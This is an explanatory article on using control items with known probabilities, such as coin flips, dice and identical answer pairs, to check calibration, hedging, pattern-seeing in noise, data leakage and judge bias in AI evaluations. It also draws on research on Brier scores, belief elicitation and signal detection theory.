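# Control items with known probabilities in evaluations of AI judgment

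## What known-probability items are and how calibration is scored

Suppose an AI model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month, and the bank does cut them. Nobody can tell from this whether 70% was the right number, because the cut is also consistent with a forecast of 55% or 95%. If the same model gives a 70% chance that a fair coin will land heads, anyone can tell before the toss that the number is wrong, because the correct probability is 50%.

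The coin question is a known-probability item, meaning that its correct probability follows from how the question is constructed. The interest-rate question is a main item, the kind that evaluations of judgment ordinarily use, and its true probability is unknown. An evaluator can mix some coin questions in with the interest-rate questions as control items, which check the test or the test-taker but don't measure the forecasting ability being evaluated. How much these controls could add depends on what the usual scores already detect.

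An evaluator can learn very little from a single main item. In *Scoring in Context*, Douven imagines two weather forecasters, one who gives rain tomorrow a probability of .25 and another who gives it .75. If it doesn't rain, neither forecaster was wrong, since neither was certain of rain, but most people would feel that the first did better. Scoring rules express that feeling as a number, which means little until it is based on many forecasts.

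### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through 64 forecasts, few enough to follow by hand.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
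|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

Calibration is exact at 75% and close at 50%. It is worst at the bottom of the scale, where two of the eight events the forecaster had ruled out happened.

Discrimination is a separate ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect ranking. The 64 forecasts above have an AUROC of about 0.77.

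A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely, and the reverse is also possible. Since 30 of the 64 events happened, a forecaster who gave each one 47% would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no help in distinguishing the events that happened from those that didn't. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about a classifier that ignores its inputs and gives every case the base rate. Conversely, halving every forecast in the table would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.77, because the ranking would stay the same.

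Real forecasts usually show some of each. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau reported a check of 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecaster could discriminate, but it rained only half the time when the forecast was 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale, but added that good agreement with frequencies does not by itself make forecasts useful, since the most useful ones are generally near 0% or 100%.

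### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compresses the table into one figure. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that came true. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For the 64 forecasts this gives

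$$\frac{8(0.25) + 16(0.0625) + 20(0.05) + 12(0) + 8(0.125)}{64} \approx 0.078,$$

an average gap of about eight percentage points. When the questions have right answers, as in a quiz, the stated probability is the model's confidence in its own answer and the frequency is the share of answers that were correct.

ECE is easy to read but has drawbacks. A forecaster who assigns every event the base rate gets an ECE of about zero. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If events given a 42% probability happen 48% of the time, and an equal number given 48% happen 42% of the time, a bin containing both shows no gap. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that the result is very sensitive to the number of bins, and that no method can reliably recover the true squared calibration error from a finite sample without further assumptions.

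Calibration is also harder to measure in language models because their stated confidence clusters on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. When answers are binned by stated confidence, most bins therefore hold few or none. A known-probability item needs no bins, because the stated probability can be compared with the correct one on that single item.

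### The Brier score and why a perfect forecaster does not get zero

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over items. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. The 64 forecasts average 0.199, while forecasting 47% every time would have averaged 0.249, so the Brier score, unlike ECE, improves with discrimination.

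Kolassa splits the 0.199 into three parts. Miscalibration adds 0.012, and discrimination (usually called resolution in this decomposition) subtracts 0.061. The largest part, 0.249, is the uncertainty of the events themselves, which depends only on how many of them happened, so no forecaster can influence it.

Papers report Brier scores on different scales, so the scale should be checked before scores are compared. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's usual figure for a yes/no question. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19 (about 0.10 on the modern scale), while giving a 30% chance of rain every day scored 0.42 (about 0.21). The version that sums over all options is still used for questions with several answers. *Intern-Decision* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report on small models that choose among listed options,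 uses it.

Now suppose the true probability is known. Let it be $p$, and let the forecast be $f$. With probability $p$ the event happens and the forecast costs $(1-f)^2$; with probability $1-p$ it doesn't happen and the forecast costs $f^2$. The expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p - 2pf + f^2.$$

Adding and subtracting $p^2$ rearranges this into

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

The first term is the lowest possible expected score, and it depends only on the event. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero only when $f = p$. Statisticians therefore call the Brier score strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected score only by giving the probability they believe.

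For a fair coin, the lowest possible expected Brier score is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A perfect forecaster gives heads 50% and scores 0.25 on every toss. A forecaster who gives heads 70% has an expected score of $0.25 + (0.7 - 0.5)^2 = 0.29$, but scores 0.09 when the coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails, and so beats the perfect forecaster half the time. Scoring actual tosses therefore only adds noise. For known-probability items, it makes sense to use the excess over the lowest expected score, here 0.04, which can be calculated without an outcome.

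The floor differs from event to event. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, compares a forecast error of ten percentage points, which raises the expected score by 0.01, with a change in the true chance from 10% to 20%, which raises it by 0.07 even when the forecasts are perfect. Hoessly also simulated 300 events with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. Perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167, and 95% of runs scored between 0.144 and 0.19. Forecasts with random errors of up to 20 points up or down had a median of 0.179, with a range from 0.156 to 0.203. These ranges overlap so much that it would often be impossible to tell from a single score on a 300-item test which kind of forecaster had produced it. Hoessly also points out that nobody can observe the true risk of an individual patient, so the floor for a set of main items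 is unknown too.

The same reasoning covers questions with more than two outcomes. Zhu and colleagues include a fair die with the options 1 to 8, where the right answer is 1/6 for each real face and zero for 7 and 8. A perfect answer has an expected score of 5/6 on their summed scale, which looks poor, but its excess is zero. A few such items can raise the overall average score even when the answers to them are perfect.

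### Three things that go by the name of a model's probability

So far "the model's probability" has meant the number the model states when asked how likely something is. Researchers also use the phrase for how often the model gives an answer when asked the same question many times, and for the probability it assigns to a possible next token (the word or piece of a word it produces at each step). All three are percentages, and they can differ for the same coin.

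Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a probability from a model on a toy problem. They described a biased coin to the model, including its exact chance of heads. Then they read the model's weights on the tokens for heads and tails, had it write out a run of 30 flips, and had it state the distribution. The token weights were far from the chance given in the prompt, while the stated distribution and the run of flips were much closer.

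A sampling setting outside the model's own calculation determines how token weights become answers. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes a model whose weights lean slightly towards heads. Under greedy sampling, which always takes the token with the highest weight, that model answers "Heads" every time, even if the weight on heads is only 51%.

Frequencies also diverge from stated chances when the sampling is random. For each of 101 chances from 0 to 1, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, told the model the chance and asked 100 times for a single draw. With their basic wording, the frequencies from the model Llama 3.1 missed the given chance by about 25 percentage points on average. The models could describe the coin well enough but had trouble producing random draws from it, and Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the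 same problem in newer models.

Token weights need the most care of the three. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a sentence about a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. It put 99.7% of its weight on "red" as the color drawn, where 50.2% would match the bag. They acknowledge that their view that the weights ought to match is a normative assumption, and it is debatable. Someone who has to name a color and wants to be right as often as possible should say red every time, so a weight of 99.7% does not show a mistaken belief about the marbles. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) call the weights the model's "Revealed Belief", in contrast to its "Stated Answer", and so assume that the weights represent what the model believes.

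The weights also change with the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Gu and colleagues describe a further problem when the model reasons before answering. The model may already have chosen a particular outcome in its reasoning, in which case the weights read afterwards mostly reflect that choice.

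Stated numbers are not necessarily the best measure. On one set of factual questions, *Depth or Description?* (2026) found that stated percentages were about as accurate as token readings but were penalized far more heavily when wrong, and that events given almost no chance came true 7% of the time. If the main items ask for a stated percentage, a coin question used as a control should too, preferably in the same format. A control tests only the quantity it asks for, so a model that can't produce random flips can still pass that question.

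### Kinds of control item

The simplest known-probability item is the transparent chance item, where the chances are clear from the question, such as a fair coin, a die, or a bag with 30 red balls and 70 blue ones. Answering takes almost no work beyond reading, so a wrong number points to a basic problem, such as a misread question, a garbled output format, or a habit of giving the same percentage for everything.

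Other items have an exact probability that the model has to compute. A drawer holds six red and four blue socks, somebody removes three red ones, and the next sock drawn at random is blue with probability 4/7. A bin holds 40 counters, three of them gold, and the chance that five random draws without replacement include at least one gold counter is about 34%. The sock item is from Zhu and colleagues' test of 96 known-probability cases, and the counter item is from their training data. The test also covers repeated medical-style tests, waiting times and gambler's ruin. Its 96 cases are 48 settings, each with the options in two orders, and a program computed every answer as an exact fraction. Such items test arithmetic and probability theory along with calibration, so an error on one is harder to interpret than an error on a coin flip. They also work well as disguised controls, which have an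 exact probability but read like main items. For example, a defect-screening problem with a stated base rate can pass for an ordinary business question.

In another kind of item, the model has to predict outcomes that cannot be predicted better than chance. For example, it might call each of 100 fair coin flips produced by a random number generator. Whatever strategy the model uses, it should get about 50 right, and it will get 65 or more right fewer than two times in a thousand. A score of 80 would mean leakage, where information about the answers has reached the model. If the model also states its confidence in each call, the correct number is 50%, and a higher one is overconfidence even if the model happened to guess well.

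Control items can also have a certain answer. For example, a box contains only black pens, and the question is whether the next pen drawn will be black. The true probability is 1, so the floor $p(1-p)$ is zero and the whole Brier score is error. Such items show whether a model pulls all its estimates towards 0.5, which a fair coin cannot show because 0.5 is the correct answer there. They are easy, though, and in the sampling experiments of Xiao and colleagues, chances of exactly 0 and 1 were the cases where the model's draws still matched the description.

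In all four kinds of item, the correct probability depends on what the answerer knows. When a coin has already landed under a cup, 50% is still the right probability of heads for anyone who hasn't looked. Mondal and colleagues vary what the answerer knows about a die roll. Once the text says that the roll was even, the right probability of a 2 rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

A Monty Hall item has no single correct answer if it leaves out what the host knew. A prize is behind one of three doors, and the player picks door 1. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, the host knows where the prize is and always opens another door that is empty. The prize is then behind door 1 with probability 1/3 and behind the remaining door with probability 2/3. If the host doesn't know where the prize is and opens one of the other doors at random, and it happens to be empty, the player sees the same thing but the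 probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2. They change because this host would sometimes have revealed the prize, and seeing an empty door rules those cases out.

A random number generator's seed, or starting value, determines everything it produces, so its output is random only to those who don't know the seed. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can work through a simple generator step by step when the prompt includes its code and seed. For a model with that information, the right probability for each flip is 0 or 1.

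## Deciding what the control is meant to test

Suppose a question gives an event an 80% chance and the model answers 60%. The wording may have made the model cautious, irrelevant details may have swayed it, or the software may have misread its answer. The 60% will be hard to interpret unless the evaluator decided beforehand which of these problems the control was meant to detect.

Controls can serve at least three purposes. They can check whether the method of asking distorts the answers, show whether the model sees patterns in noise, and test the evaluation itself, since nobody should reliably beat chance on random outcomes. A plain question about a coin flip is of some use for the first purpose but almost none for the second, because it gives the model nothing to find a pattern in.

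### The way answers are elicited

Economists who study beliefs can't observe the probability a person holds, only the one they report. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, addressed this by asking for a probability that was already on the screen. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, along with the chance that a random draw would pick the red one, such as 8 in 10. The researchers first asked them how likely it was that the draw had picked the red urn.

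Each student's report determined their chance of winning $8. A student who reported $q$ as the chance of red won with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. Each of these is one minus the Brier score, so a truthful report gives the best overall chance of winning. When the true chance of red is 80%, the rule works as follows.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
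|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. That will tempt anyone who wants a decent chance of the prize either way, or who doesn't average the two columns correctly. One student explained afterwards that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the money anyway.

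The instructions told every student that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact winning chances for each report they considered, and 41.5% of their reports differed from the probability on the screen, compared with 21.7% in the group without those details. Nearly all of the difference came from probabilities other than 50%, where 52.8% of reports were wrong with the details and 20.3% without. When the right answer was 50%, the error rates were similar, at 24.6% and 23.8%.

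The extra errors were mostly toward 50%. For probabilities other than one half, 28.3% of all reports were wrong in that direction when students saw the details, compared with 5.8% when they didn't. A third group learned the details gradually, from feedback after each round, and its error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. A fourth group had the details plus a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. Its error rate for probabilities other than one half was 39.8%, about twice the rate without details, so poor arithmetic can explain only part of the effect. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the shift toward 50%, but it reuses the original data.

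The bias also affected harder questions. After the first report, the students saw balls drawn from the selected urn and had to revise their estimates, which takes some probability theory. When the correct answer was well away from both the middle and the ends of the scale, students with the payment details answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students without them. In this experiment, a bias that was easy to detect on control questions with known answers also appeared where people had to form a judgment.

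Danz and colleagues showed that such a bias can change a study's conclusion. In 2007, Niederle and Vesterlund found that men chose to enter a competition more often than women who performed equally well, and that men's greater confidence explained part of the gap. In Danz and colleagues' version of the experiment, students added two-digit numbers, chose between a fixed rate per sum and a tournament among four people, and finally stated their chance of having ranked first.

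Without the payment details, men rated their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar performance did. Taking confidence into account reduced the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 points to 15, in line with the original study. With the details, the confidence gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, and taking confidence into account barely changed the entry gap (36 points before, 38 after). A researcher who had run only the second version would have concluded that confidence did not help explain the entry gap.

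The groups were small, with 74 and 68 students. The difference between the two confidence gaps is 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so on its own it could be due to chance. It is more convincing alongside the urn results, which predict that the larger gap will shrink.

Language models also seem to pull their forecasts toward the middle. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that the language models in their forecasting system hedge, often giving about 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. They suspect that training on human feedback is responsible. But nobody knows the true probability of a real event, and a forecaster with little information may be right to stay near the middle. A control can separate hedging from lack of information. If the question states that the chance is 85% and the model still answers 60%, lack of information can't be the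 reason. If it answers 85%, the model can use the scale properly, and the hedging on real events must arise when it forms the estimate.

A failure on this kind of control is mainly evidence about the prompt, the answer format or the scoring instructions, so the evaluator has reason to change those and ask again before concluding anything about the model's judgment. The evaluator can also repeat Danz and colleagues' comparison on the model itself, running the same controls once with the scoring rule explained and once without, because students playing for $8 are a poor guide to how a language model will react. The controls need probabilities well away from 50%, because the students' bias didn't show at 50%.

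### Seeing patterns in noise

A model that can repeat a stated probability may still be overconfident when a question contains a lot of detail that predicts nothing. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) studied this in people, using a series of tasks they meant to be impossible. Participants first looked at examples, which were labeled with the correct answers for one group and unlabeled for the other. They then classified new cases and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each of their answers was right.

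In the stocks task, participants learned to read charts of price and trading volume, then said whether each of 12 stocks had risen or fallen over the following month. The group with unlabeled examples got 44.0% right, slightly worse than guessing, but had a mean confidence of 67.1%. In another task, participants judged whether small drawings were by European or Asian children. Confidence was again around 67%, and accuracy was barely above 50%.

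| Task | Examples | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Unlabeled | 44.0% | 67.1% |
| Stocks | Labeled | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| Children's drawings | Unlabeled | 52.3% | 67.7% |
| Children's drawings | Labeled | 54.1% | 66.7% |
| Drawings, with a warning | Unlabeled | 45.6% | 62.7% |
| Drawings, with a warning | Labeled | 57.7% | 63.1% |
| Handwriting | Unlabeled | 53.3% | 64.5% |
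| Handwriting | Labeled | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| Ulcers | Unlabeled | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Ulcers | Labeled | 76.3% | 70.2% |

One objection is that people expect an experimenter to set tasks that can be done. Fischhoff and Slovic therefore repeated the drawings task, but warned participants that it might well be impossible and told them not to hesitate to answer 50% every time if they felt totally uncertain. Mean confidence fell by only about five points, and just 6 of the 76 participants answered 50% throughout. The warning was rather weak, and Fischhoff and Slovic thought that participants would have to be told outright that the task was impossible. A language model might also answer as if its evaluator had set a task that can be done.

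The answer scale may also have exaggerated the overconfidence. When the lowest possible answer is 50%, someone who has no idea but varies their answers a little can only err upward, which raises the mean. An evaluator can avoid this by asking for the probability of a named outcome, such as the stock having risen, on a scale from 0% to 100%, so that random variation can go either way.

#### Chance has to be built in

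The handwriting and ulcer tasks in the table were also supposed to be impossible. In the handwriting task, participants judged whether an American or a European had written a short Latin sentence. Fischhoff and Slovic had tested the samples on 20 students and kept only those that 40% to 60% of the students classified correctly. Participants who first saw ten labeled samples still got 77.0% right. In the ulcer task, people with no medical training judged from seven signs whether an ulcer was malignant. They got 76.3% right after seeing eight labeled cases, and participants in a later experiment got 70.5% right after seeing a single labeled pair.

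Confidence above 50% was therefore reasonable on these tasks, and participants with labeled examples were even slightly underconfident. If people do no better than guessing in a trial, that shows only that those people couldn't do the task with the information they had. A language model may have learned the relevant patterns in training, so an evaluator can't assume a question is impossible just because it looks impossible or because humans fail at it.

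Fischhoff and Slovic made the outcome random in one task. They generated fictitious voting records for 8 or 20 precincts over 4 or 8 past elections, drew the winners separately at random, and asked participants to predict the next winner from a poll of the precincts. Since the poll carried no information about the winner, the correct odds of being right were 1 to 1. Participants' median odds were between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1 across the six groups, or probabilities of 67% to 83%.

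It is easy to see how such records could mislead. Each precinct has a 1 in 16 chance of having sided with the winner in all four of four past elections. With 20 precincts, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{20} \approx 0.72.$$

Most participants who had a table of that size with the winners marked could therefore have found a precinct whose vote had matched the winner every time.

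Even so, odds above 1 to 1 weren't necessarily a mistake, because the instructions described the precincts as randomly selected and didn't say that the numbers were made up. In a real election, a poll of 20 randomly selected precincts would be some evidence of the result. About a quarter of the participants who didn't see past winners visibly added up the precinct votes, which is a sensible way to use a real poll. The instructions for a fair version of this control therefore have to state what decided each winner, such as a coin toss. They can still include the voting records as a distraction.

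If a model answers 70% on an item of that kind, it has treated noise as evidence, and its confidence on main items with a lot of background detail is suspect. It would help to include a few items where the detail does predict the outcome. The mean confidence of Fischhoff and Slovic's participants stayed between about 60% and 75% on all the tasks in the table, while accuracy ranged from 44% to 77%. Their confidence depended too little on whether the detail was informative, and an evaluator can detect this only by comparing noise items with informative ones.

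### Faults in the evaluation

Suppose an evaluation asks a model to call 40 coin flips that a random number generator has already decided, and the model gets 30 right. If it had no information about the results, the probability of getting 30 or more right is

$$\frac{1}{2^{40}}\sum_{k=30}^{40}\binom{40}{k} \approx 0.0011,$$

or about 1 in 900. Skill can't help with fair flips, so the likelier explanations are leakage and grading errors. The results might be in a file that the model can open, or the evaluation might reveal each result before the model's answer is final. The grading program might also count a reply that mentions both heads and tails as correct. A score of 10 out of 40 is just as improbable, and might mean that somebody has reversed the answer key.

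A high score can still be luck, especially when many models take the test. If 50 models each called a separate set of 40 flips, the chance that at least one would get 30 or more right is about 5%. If they all call the same flips, their scores aren't independent. For example, if 30 of the flips came up heads, every model that always says heads would score 30. The evaluator can check for luck by generating new flips and running the test again, because a high score would normally recur only if a fault in the software caused it.

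A control of forty coin flips can detect only a large leak. A model that has seen the results of half the flips and guesses the rest will get 30 right on average. If it has seen a tenth of them, it will average 22, which is too close to the 20 expected from guessing to stand out. Stated confidence can help reveal a small leak, because a model that gives 99% to a few flips and gets them all right has probably seen those answers.

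Passing the test also doesn't show that the main items are free of leakage. The result of last year's election can be both in a model's training data and on the internet, while newly generated coin flips can't be in either. Alur and colleagues tested their system on past events and set its search tools to return only older articles, but they still estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the intended date. For example, a search for analysis of Google's stock price might return an article that reveals where the price ended up.

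#### Planting a leak to test the detector

Finding leakage in training data is harder. Evaluators often compare a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end, and suspect leakage if the earlier scores are better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this kind of check to five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's cutoff. The check flagged four of the five for leakage, although none could have memorized an answer. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, so they legitimately do better on earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that evaluators can't distinguish this advantage from leakage using only the forecasts and outcomes.

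They therefore tested other methods on a leak they had created. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that the news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 of these documents.

On questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same (a difference of -0.003). With one document per question, the copy exposed to the outcomes had a Brier score about 0.01 better, and with 64 documents it was 0.063 better. These are large effects for a forecasting benchmark. On one version of ForecastBench, which draws many of its questions from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1076 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.1221, a difference of 0.0145.

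Partial leakage does so much damage because the Brier score squares the error. Suppose a forecast made without leaked information is 40% and the event happens. The score is 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

Zhang and Stadie then looked for a sudden change in scores at the date where the leak ended. The change was 0.052 for the copy with the leak and 0.012 for the clean copy, so the method could distinguish them. But 0.052 was more than double the true average inflation on the affected questions, which was 0.024. One reason was that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model had become more inclined to answer "no", so it did worse on later questions. The experiment also covers only one base model, with the leak added in a short extra round of training.

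An evaluator can do something similar on a small scale without training anything. If the coin flips are there to detect leaks, it makes sense to put their results in a file the model can read and confirm that the score rises and the alarm goes off. A normal score on the flips is then better evidence that nothing leaked, because the evaluator has seen the test catch a leak.

### Identical answers for AI judges

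Many evaluations rely on an AI judge, a model that reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The nearest equivalent of a coin flip is a pair of identical answers. The judge should call a tie or, if it has to choose, pick the first and second about equally often over many pairs. A steady preference can't come from quality, so it points to the position of the answers or something else in the setup.

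Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, named such preferences after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public collection of good and bad answers, and showed two judge models an answer next to an exact copy of it. Neither model picked a winner in any of the 102 pairs, under either a neutral instruction or a strict one. Each of these four results is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%. In a later run with two other models, gpt-oss-120b picked a winner in 2 of 102 pairs under the neutral instruction. Usami and colleagues didn't certify that result because a true rate above their 5% limit was still plausible.

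In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary duplicate answers but picked a winner in all 80 trials with blank ones. The errors came from how the model handled empty input, so a system that removes blank answers beforehand would avoid them. Pooling the trials gives an error rate of 67%, which could be mistaken for a serious bias in judging.

Passing this control is little evidence that the judge can recognize a better answer, because a judge that always called a tie would also pass. Qwen2.5-32B picked no winners among the duplicates under either the strict or the neutral instruction. But when one answer was better according to the benchmark, it chose that answer 82% of the time under the neutral instruction and only 59% under the strict one, mostly because the strict instruction made it call more ties.

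Exact copies may also be too easy to recognize. In tests by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on every ordinary duplicate. But when it was given 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, with each pair shown in both orders, it chose the same position both times in 58 of them. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges also called a tie on every pair of identical plain answers, but the order of the answers affected their verdicts when only one answer displayed what looked like citations.

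Near-duplicates are a more demanding test, but a tie is no longer certain to be the right verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judge models compare pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other. With a plain prompt that asked which summary was better, the judges almost never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. They called a tie in roughly 71% to 84% of cases when the prompt listed criteria to consider first, and in 82% to 94% when they had to write down their evidence before scoring. Some of the paraphrases may have been better than others, so none of these rates is clearly correct. But the summaries were the same under all three prompts, so a low tie rate may be due to a fault in the prompt rather than in the judge.

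Another check is to reverse the order of two different answers, since the better answer stays better in either position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that chose every winner by coin toss would change its choice in about half of the pairs. Some of the changes may come from pairs of equally good summaries, where neither choice was correct.

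## Choosing the kind and number of controls: catch trials in psychophysics

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how well people perceive physical stimuli, such as faint tones or small differences in speed. Many of its experiments include catch trials. Some have no signal, so an observer who reports one has made a false alarm. Others have a signal too strong to miss, so an error suggests a lapse, meaning a response unrelated to the stimulus. A lapse can happen when the observer blinks, for example.

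Evaluators of AI models can borrow both ideas. Pairs of identical answers and randomly generated voting records work like no-signal trials because they contain nothing to find. A question about a box that contains only black pens works like a trial that is too easy to get wrong.

### Hits and false alarms

In a yes/no detection task, some trials contain a signal and the rest don't, and the observer says whether each one does. A yes is a hit if there was a signal and a false alarm if there wasn't. The hit rate alone is a poor measure of hearing or eyesight, because an observer who always said yes would score 100%. The hit rate depends on willingness to say yes as well as on sensitivity, and that willingness is easy to change. White, Moreland and Rolfs (2022) shifted it greatly in a detection task by varying the payoffs and how often a stimulus appeared.

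Suppose a cautious observer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, while an eager observer has rates of 95% and 50%. The older way to compare them is the correction for guessing. It assumes that an observer detects the signal on some share $p$ of the signal trials and guesses on the others, saying yes as often as on trials without a signal. If $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

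$$h = p + (1-p)f, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{h-f}{1-f}.$$

The result is 0.75 for the cautious observer and 0.90 for the eager one, who therefore seems clearly better.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, drops the assumption that an observer either detects a signal or doesn't. Every trial produces some evidence of a signal, even when there is only noise. The amount varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and a signal shifts the whole curve upward. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity is the distance between the noise curve and the signal curve, measured in standard deviations:

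$$d' = z(h) - z(f).$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.8)$ is 0.84.

The cautious observer's cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above the middle of the noise curve, because 20% of that curve lies beyond it. It is also 0.84 below the middle of the signal curve, so the curves are 1.68 apart. The eager observer's cutoff is at the middle of the noise curve and 1.64 below the middle of the signal curve. Measured by the distance between the curves, the two observers are almost equally sensitive, and they differ mainly in how much evidence they need before they say yes.

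| Measure | Cautious observer | Eager observer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| Correct answers, if half the trials have a signal | 80% | 72.5% |
| Correction for guessing | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| $d'$ | 1.68 | 1.64 |

Which observer scores higher depends on the measure, so the choice of measure needs a justification. Researchers found one by making the same observer more or less willing to say yes and recording how the hit rate changed. The correction for guessing and signal detection theory predict different results when the observer is cautious.

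| False-alarm rate | Hit rate predicted by the correction for guessing | Hit rate predicted by signal detection theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76% | 36% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 88% | 95% |
| 80% | 95% | 99% |

The plot of hit rates against false-alarm rates is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which gives AUROC its name. The correction for guessing predicts a straight line, while signal detection theory predicts a bowed one. According to the US National Academies, extensive testing led researchers to reject the high-threshold model, on which the correction is based. David Green and John Swets argued for signal detection theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which criticized traditional methods for failing to separate sensitivity from response bias.

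Swets argued in a later article that every index of accuracy implies some model of how people decide. The model behind $d'$ assumes that the noise and signal curves are equally wide. If they were, plotting $z(h)$ against $z(f)$ would always give a line with a slope of 1, but Swets reports that the slopes in real data vary. It is therefore best to publish the hit and false-alarm rates along with any index calculated from them.

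*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that signal detection theory applies wherever someone must tell two types of stimuli apart. That includes a model reviewing computer programs for bugs. If every program in the test had a bug, a model that flagged everything would get the best score, so the evaluator also needs bug-free programs, which are the no-signal trials.

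### Trials that are too easy to miss

Psychophysicists usually want to measure a threshold, the weakest stimulus an observer can detect with some fixed accuracy, such as 75%. They test several strengths and fit a curve of accuracy against strength. When the observer chooses between two options, the curve rises from 50% (pure guessing) to nearly 100%. Lapses lower the top of the curve. An observer who ignores the stimulus and guesses on 4% of trials will get at most 98% right, however strong the stimulus is.

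An analysis that ignores lapses can badly misestimate the slope of the psychometric function. *The psychometric function I*, by Wichmann and Hill, gives an example with six blocks of 50 trials. The observer answers the first 49 trials at the highest stimulus strength correctly, then blinks on the last one, guesses, and gets it wrong. If the fitted curve has to reach 100%, this one error cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A steep curve that reaches 100% makes an error at high strength almost impossible, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate the error. When Wichmann and Hill allowed the top of the curve to be anywhere from 94% to 100%, the slope was 1.062, almost the same as before the error.

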